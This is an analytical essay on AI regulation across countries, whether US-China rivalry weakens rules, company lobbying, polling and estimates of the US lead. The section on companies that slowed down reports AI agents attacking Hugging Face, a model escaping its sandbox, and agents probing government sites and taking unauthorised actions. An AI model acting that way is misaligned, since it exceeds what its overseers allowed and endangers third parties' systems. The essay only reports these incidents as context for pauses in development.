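### Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Japan passed its first AI law in May 2025. The law promotes research and use, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and lets officials investigate harmful uses and advise companies. It contains no penalties. The government explained that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. It wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A law without penalties was a way to respond to the unease while avoiding strict rules that would have undermined that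 aim.

South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell people when a service uses generative AI. For "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan decisions, they must manage risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Legislators stated two purposes in the first article, protecting people's rights and strengthening national competitiveness. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and legislators evidently thought it could do so while requiring labels.

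The United Kingdom's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in July 2024 but then postponed the bill, officially because it was still refining its proposals. People in the party told reporters in early 2025 that ministers were afraid of making Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to the Trump administration.

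Britain is the clearest example here of regulatory competition. It was trying to attract investment from American companies that could easily put their offices and data centers elsewhere, not to stay ahead of China in frontier AI. A duty on frontier developers would have applied to those same companies. It is unclear whether they would have left, since a rule on sales in Britain would still have applied to them.

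### Italy's month without ChatGPT

One European regulator has forced a leading AI product offline in its country. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there the next day. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information, and did not check whether users were children. A software fault had also exposed some users' conversations and payment details ten days before the order.

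The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate, but the regulator is independent of the government and didn't need his approval. The regulator set out what OpenAI had to change. The company published more information about its use of data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT came back on April 28.

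Rivalry did not prevent this stop, which ended because OpenAI met conditions that it could fulfil in four weeks. In January 2025 the same regulator also ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had answered the regulator's questions by denying that European law applied to the company.

Italy's order is a weak precedent for stopping AI development. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for a month while OpenAI kept working in California, so the order didn't cause any Italian laboratory to fall behind a foreign one. The case does show that a medium-sized country acting alone can get a powerful company to make changes, as long as the company finds them acceptable.

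### How the countries compare

A country's position in the competition does not predict how strict its rules will be. China has tightened its rules on AI products while trying to catch up with the United States. Japan and South Korea, which are further behind, passed their first AI laws during the same competition, though these laws are mild. The EU was well behind both when it adopted the AI Act and when it later postponed parts of it, so the size of the gap alone cannot explain the postponement.

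These governments' rules differ more in strictness than in content. Each government was more willing to regulate products and uses than to limit how capable a model may become. Even the EU, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, does not cap those models' capability.

| Country | Position in late 2026 | Change in strictness since 2023 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
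| United States | Has the strongest models | Looser federal rules, stricter ones in some states | Keeping American "dominance"; in the states, preventing catastrophic harm |
| China | Months behind, but has the best open-weight models | Stricter on content, labels and companions; no cap on development | Balancing development and security |
| European Union | Behind both and dependent on American technology | Much stricter in 2024; partly delayed in 2026, with new bans | Protecting safety and rights; then late standards and high costs |
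| Italy | Depends on foreign models | Four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023, then lifted | Privacy and the protection of children |
| Japan | Behind in developing and using AI | Slightly stricter: a first law, without penalties | Catching up and calming public unease |
| South Korea | Behind, aiming for third place | Stricter: labels and risk duties, with small fines | Protecting rights and strengthening competitiveness |
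| United Kingdom | Strong in research, dependent on American companies | Little change: binding rules promised, then postponed | More time to refine the proposals |

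## Is rivalry the cause of weak rules or an argument for them?

In 2024, while California's legislators debated SB 1047, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but gave a different reason, so the bill's failure doesn't show that warnings about China defeated it.

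Rivalry is a cause of weak rules if governments would have adopted stronger ones without it. Whether the people who cite China believe what they say is a separate question. A senator who fears China may vote as he would have without that fear, and a lobbyist who doesn't believe the argument may use it to change the vote of a senator who does.

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the contest between the United States and China largely explains why the United States has not regulated the race among its own companies. He thinks only an agreement with China would make it possible to control those companies (The Irish Times, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks much of the supposed race is talk, spread by people who profit from it.

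### Four explanations

Besides fearing China, a government might regulate AI lightly because companies lobbied it, because its politicians dislike regulation in general, or because it hopes for economic growth. Each motive should leave different evidence.

| Motive | What should follow | How the record compares |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of China | Officials accept costs to American companies to keep China behind, and tolerate rules that cause little delay | Biden's chip controls and reporting duty fit; later plans to sell more chips to China fit less well |
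| Lobbying | Policy follows companies' requests, including those with little bearing on security | The administration took up the companies' request to override state laws; Congress did not |
| Dislike of regulation | The same politicians oppose rules where no foreign rival is involved, and policy changes with the party in power | Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day; but Republicans also backed rules on deepfakes |
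| Hope of growth | Countries that are not competing for first place also hold back | Britain postponed its bill, and Japan passed a law without penalties |

The chip sales are hard to reconcile with the view that fear alone drives American policy. In September 2025 the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". David Sacks argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China builds its own. He may be right, but if "beating China" can justify both withholding chips and selling them, we can't predict much about what an official will do from his use of the phrase.

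Officials' private remarks are better evidence of sincerity than their speeches. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Those officials had some reason to perform for journalists, but they seem to have meant what they said. Yet they imposed the reporting duty that Trump later repealed, so sincere fear of China was evidently not enough to produce weak rules.

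The claim that politicians oppose AI rules because they dislike regulation in general also has exceptions. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Yet Cruz was the lead sponsor of the Take It Down Act, which regulates websites.

### From Facebook's defence to AI policy

Technology companies were using China as an argument years before ChatGPT. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. In case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, the notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and added that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes show that Facebook had prepared the argument for a question about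 monopoly, a subject far removed from national defence, though they don't show whether Zuckerberg privately believed it.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) follows the argument from there. AI Now is an American research institute that wants tighter control of large technology companies, so it is hardly neutral, but the episodes are specific and mostly public:

- **Antitrust.** In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of several competition bills. A group of former defence officials then sent Congress a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.
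- **Privacy.** A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hurt American companies in a "global race with China".
- **AI.** The Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI, without clearly defining them.

AI Now concludes that a "sporadic talking point" became an institutionalised position. But the argument did not always sway policy. Biden rejected it outright in his 2021 order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. In December 2020, under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission had sued to break up Facebook despite the rivalry with China. And one of the main reasons the privacy bill stalled in 2022 was that Californian politicians did not want a federal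 law to override their own.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition and hostility between countries. One of them, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". In 2018 Zuckerberg had opposed regulation for the opposite reason, warning that consent rules for facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors who faced looser rules.

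Opponents of antitrust, privacy and AI laws have all used this argument, so its use in any one debate is weak evidence that rivalry decided that debate. The argument could still be true, even when a company makes it for selfish reasons.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. The responses from OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) allow an unusually direct comparison, because all three companies were writing to the same officials about the same rival.

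| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Relief for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Federal law to override state laws on frontier models | Not among its main requests |
| Training data | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | The same, plus privacy exemptions for public information | Not among its main requests |
| Chip exports | Let more countries buy without a cap | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Tighter limits, including on the H20, a chip designed for China |
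| Government testing | Voluntary | Standards developed with industry | More government capacity, and compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Electricity | Faster permits and more power lines | The same | The same, and 50 more gigawatts by 2027 |

OpenAI invoked China most heavily. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions in its submission, with at least one supporting every proposal. OpenAI argued that state laws help Chinese companies because states can enforce them more easily against American ones. The argument has some merit, since California can fine OpenAI much more easily than it can fine DeepSeek. But the difference matters only if complying is expensive enough to slow a company down, and OpenAI did not estimate the cost. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, said that if companies let the federal government test their models,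 part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

Security is a weaker explanation for the copyright request. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use all data and Americans had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Authors and publishers were suing OpenAI at the time, so it had a large financial interest in fair use whatever China did. A court ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily stop American companies from training on the books. They could pay for licences, and would not lose their lead unless the prices were ruinous.

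Google also asked for protection from wrongly granted patents, and mentioned the growing number of American patents going to Chinese owners. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, treating it as a reason for rules. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and to restrict chips further. After the White House published its plan, the company argued in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that transparency standards were among the "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership".

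Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, wrote that the companies disagreed most visibly about chip exports. Their positions fairly closely matched their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the export controls "misguided". Google, which rents out computing power abroad, complained about burdens on cloud companies. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wanted the controls tightened. If the companies were only reporting what they knew about China, their answers should have been more alike.

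However, self-interest risks explaining everything if it explains both why OpenAI wants fewer rules and why Anthropic wants more. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes but supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests Anthropic already runs. To be useful, the explanation has to predict which rules a company will support. It does this well for chips and copyright, but less well for Anthropic's call for compulsory testing, which would bind Anthropic too.

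### Money and appointments

The companies backed their requests with money. Transformer reports that Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Those six gifts made up 2.5% of the total. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs and spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all issues in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

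These sums show how much the companies cared about the outcome, but not whether the spending secured it. The industry failed to save the moratorium on state laws in 2025, and the campaign groups it funded did badly in the 2026 elections.

Appointments may have mattered more than donations. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. The industry has little need to lobby officials who already share its views. Such officials may sincerely hold views that suit their former employers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of lobbying from those of sincere belief.

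Transformer's account should also be discounted somewhat. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder financed two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's approach to China. Its author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent sources.

### How much of the race is talk?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and that many who talk of a Chinese threat benefit from the investment and loose rules that follow. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit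 of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

Chinese plans give him some support. According to Transformer, the "AI+" initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI, at least 12 times China's $50 billion to $80 billion.

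Talk of an AI race could start one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe American leaders announcing a race and investing accordingly. Chinese leaders take the investment as a sign of hostile intent and respond with their own, which American leaders then cite as proof that they were right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The evidence that this has already happened is thin. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The complaint is plausible, but it is one person's impression.

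Critics of this view can also quote Chinese documents. China set its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, before most American politicians had given the subject much thought. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In 2025 the computer scientist Wen Gao, writing in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers", as Abiri reports. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their smaller budgets may reflect export controls and scarce capital more than what they would do with more chips.

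Both sides have a point, because they are often talking about different kinds of competition. China is plainly competing with the United States for technology, markets and military strength. There is much less evidence that its government is racing to build AGI because it believes the first country to do so will dominate forever. This distinction gives only limited reassurance to a country considering a unilateral pause, since a competitor a few months behind could overtake it without intending to race. It matters more for an agreement, because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories would give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced models.

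The United States has misjudged a rival before. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence officials predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the resulting "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been about four. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy's administration kept expanding its arsenal and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

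The Soviet Union was a real and dangerous rival throughout, but the Americans misjudged how far along its missile program was, and that mistake was enough to change what they built. Satellites could eventually settle the question because they could photograph missiles on launch pads. Anyone can test a Chinese AI model once it is public, but satellite photographs can't show what a government intends to do with the next one.

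### Does mentioning China change voters' minds?

Polls mostly show that voters want rules for AI, which is evidence against the idea that politicians refuse to regulate it because voters fear China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, so both of the countries said to be racing were in the top three. Political ideology made no clear difference across the sample.

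That question mentions no drawback, which makes it easy to agree. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about a tradeoff between rules and speed. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's group, which had little reason to want that result. However, the question presented the tradeoff only as slower development and did not mention China.

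Another much-quoted poll did cover competition. In July 2024 *Time* reported that American voters preferred safe AI to racing China, with 75% of both Democrats and Republicans choosing caution. The figures come from a survey of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. People could choose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Since the careful option also promised protection from foreign adversaries, someone worried about China could choose it too. The poll shows that voters don't automatically equate security with speed, but not how they would weigh a safety rule that really did help China.

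No published experiment seems to have tested whether mentioning China changes support for domestic AI rules. Researchers would have to give randomly chosen people different versions of a question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes 2024 work by Heinrich and Witko that tested a different message. They found that framing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

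The closest experiment on China dates from June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a short text about AI competition with China. Those who read about the risks of an arms race agreed more with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI, while those who read a nationalist text agreed with both about equally. The way the competition is described therefore seems to affect opinion, but the questions were about military spending and diplomacy, not about what companies may do.

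*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as beneficial were much more willing to support its military use. Unexpectedly, so were people who saw AI as risky. Perhaps they thought their own army should have AI because it is dangerous, which is roughly the reasoning behind an arms race. But the survey did not test this explanation by randomly varying how threatening a rival seemed.

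A proper experiment to test whether mentioning China changes support for a safety rule would be cheap. One group would read that a proposed rule might delay American companies by three months, and another would read the same sentence plus a statement that China has no such rule. If about half the first group supported the rule, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Even a clear result would describe only voters, though, and senators and presidents were the ones who rejected the rules.

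### What a fair test would look like

Researchers can't observe how the United States would have regulated advanced AI without its rivalry with China, because the rivalry has lasted throughout the period in which anyone has tried to regulate it. Other things also kept changing during that period. For example, Trump took office in the same week in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, so either event could explain a change in policy that spring.

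Comparing different rules within one country provides a little evidence about whether rivalry weakens them. American legislators accepted a law on sexual deepfakes and refused limits on frontier development, as one would expect if rivalry mattered. But frontier limits also threaten the industry's most valuable products and address harms that nobody has yet suffered, so lobbying and ordinary caution would produce the same pattern even without rivalry.

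A better test is to look at how legislatures respond to sudden news about China. Researchers could compare how state bills on frontier AI fared before and after DeepSeek's release, and do the same for bills on a topic unrelated to the race, such as children's use of social media. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of frontier AI bills passing a committee fell from 30% to 20%, while the share of social media bills fell from 30% to 28%. The general political mood would account for 2 points of the fall in frontier AI bills, and the news from China for up to 8. That conclusion would hold only if the two pass rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and if the industry did not step up its lobbying on just one kind of bill.

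An agreement between Washington and Beijing would test Ferguson's argument better than any of these comparisons. If the argument is right, Congress should find it much easier to regulate American companies once China has accepted similar, verifiable limits. If Congress still refused, that would show rivalry was not the main obstacle.

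## Does competition speed up AI, and would restrictions cost a country its lead?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that a few months at most usually separate the leading American AI companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). An American company that stopped work for three months would therefore have more reason to fear being overtaken by another American company than by a Chinese one. A national rule that slowed all the American companies equally would remove the risk of falling behind each other and leave only the risk of falling behind China.

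### What makes companies hurry

Companies time some announcements to compete with each other, rather than in response to events in China. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Some companies have also been releasing models more often. According to Raschka's comparison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, and Fable 5.2 was in the lead by the start of December. In China, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, at intervals of about seven, four and two months, according to the timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*. But Lambert's full list of key open-weight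 releases shows no such acceleration, with four in 2023, four in 2024, six in 2025 and four in the first ten months of 2026. Short intervals are also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can split the same progress into more releases.

Chinese companies have domestic rivals too. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes their market as "brutally competitive" and far more crowded than the market for closed models, which has four serious providers. Competition from Moonshot and DeepSeek would give Zhipu reason to hurry even if it had no American rivals.

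Shortened testing is stronger evidence that competition affects safety. OpenAI's testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that staff and outside testers now had only days to test the newest models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of the change but hardly all of it, because people still need time to think of dangers that automated tests don't cover. Days later, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to American developers as well as Chinese ones.

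Rivalry between states has clearly led governments to offer money and quicker permits. In 2022 the US Congress set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, largely because of China. China created a third state chip fund in May 2024, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). In January 2025 Biden offered federal land for AI data centers, and that July Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, directing agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Chip factories take years to build, so these measures will matter more for the models of 2028 than for those of 2026. Private investment in American AI is also far larger than the US subsidies. It was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in Chinese AI, according to figures that Abiri cites.

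Rivalry isn't the only reason for the recent acceleration either. Amodei considers the main cause to be AI's growing ability to help build its successors. That ability would speed up even a laboratory with no competitors, although the laboratory would be under less pressure to use it immediately.

Competition can also occasionally spread precautions. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He is judging his own company's strategy, and the acceleration could easily outweigh the spread of precautions.

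### Companies that slowed down anyway

If competition made it impossible to stop, no company would have stopped in 2026. OpenAI did so twice.

On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement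 learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about five weeks after the first announcement.

The second pause came that month, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that it was the company's second in three months. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and by its later account the pause ran from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. The new model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would take unauthorised actions to finish them.

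At a staff meeting before the second pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though its concerns may still have been sincere.

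Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

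The AI Futures Project got a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because, while one training run waits, Anthropic's staff can go on improving methods, running smaller experiments and working on existing models.

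In the same model, a shorter but repeated wait has a larger effect. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. The delays add up because each model helps build the next, so every generation starts late. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions, and no one can check them yet.

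A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a coincidence.

These episodes refute the strongest version of the claim about competition, that nobody can slow down unless everybody does. But they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year, because the stops lasted weeks, OpenAI's followed alarming behaviour by its own systems, and both companies stayed among the leaders.

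### How long is the American lead?

In June 2026 David Sacks said that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and could lose this lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Researchers who measure the gap usually compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

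Raschka compared each open-weight model's release date with the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on one index. By this measure, several major open-weight models since 2024 lagged by two to six months, including Llama 3.1 (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days). Epoch AI, a research institute, combined many tests into its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three.

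METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, used METR's data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so this ratio, 0.8 of a doubling, represents 4.4 months of progress.

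Other methods give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at cyber skills, where the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that the estimated lag depended heavily on whether the test questions were public.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, in Moriarty | The United States and China | 6 to 9 months |
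| Amodei, in StanislavKrym | American frontier companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match it | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
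| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

One reason for the disagreement is that developers can prepare for public tests. They may train on similar questions on purpose, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident. Outsiders can't do this with private tests, on which the lag is about twice as long as on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

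The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the American model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. An official can therefore truthfully say that China is two or three months behind, depending on the week.

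The estimated lag also depends on which older model counts as equal to the newer one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus on one index in December 2024 and was 9.8 months behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests and compared DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, which had come out about seven months before it.

For this reason, it is also unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap fell from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's figure for the average gap has risen by a month.

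These figures compare released models, so they only approximate the gap between countries. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Unreleased models could make the true American lead longer or shorter, depending on which country built them. Most of the estimates fall between three and nine months, and a single number should come with an explanation of what it measures.

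The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays the same, if AI progress speeds up. With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for task length, a lead of 4.4 months means handling tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled every three months instead, the same lead would mean handling tasks about 2.8 times as long.

### What a delay would do to the lead

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and a rule delays its progress by *d* months. Part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, so a share *k* of the delay passes on to the follower. The leader reaches its next level of capability *d* months late and the follower reaches the same level *kd* months late. The new lead is therefore L + kd − d, or

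**L − d(1 − k).**

If the lead is 7.5 months, the middle of Sacks's range, and half of a three-month delay passes on, the lead falls to 7.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 6 months. Three such delays reduce it to 3 months, and five eliminate it. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on *k*.

| Share of the delay that passes to the follower | Lead after one three-month delay | Lead after three |
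|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | The follower is 1.5 months ahead |
| Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| Nine tenths | 7.2 months | 6.6 months |

At *k* = 0.5, a rule would have to delay American progress by 12 to 18 months to erase the lead that Sacks described. If none of the delay were passed on, 6 to 9 months would be enough. The risk is greater if Raschka's figure of about three months is right, because a three-month delay would then use up half the lead even at *k* = 0.5.

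The *d* in the formula is how much later a capability arrives, which can be far less than the time a procedure takes. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Even if the postponement applied to every American company, the country would lose little more than a day of its lead at *k* = 0.5. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would take one month off the lead, because it delays the automation of AI research by about two months in Lifland's model.

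The formula also assumes that the lead would have stayed the same without the rule. If the follower was already catching up, a critic may blame the rule for a loss that would have happened anyway.

### How much of a delay reaches the follower?

Nobody has measured *k* directly. In Li Gan's model, the leader stops completely and the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, which implies that *k* averages 0.5 over that year. Gan's numbers are also illustrative, so this is hardly independent support for the figure.

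Distillation is the clearest way that a delay to American models would also delay Chinese ones. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can't copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, so if an American model is three months late, the progress a Chinese company would make by distilling it is late as well.

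Because of distillation, a rule's effect on the lead also depends on which step it delays. If a rule delays a model's release while officials examine it but lets the company use the model internally, the company's own research may hardly slow down, and its Chinese competitors can't train on the model's answers until it is released. Such a rule could conceivably lengthen the lead, though the company would lose sales.

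RogerDearnaley thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If he is right, the American companies' lead has grown but *k* has fallen, because a follower that can no longer copy the leader has less reason to slow down when the leader does.

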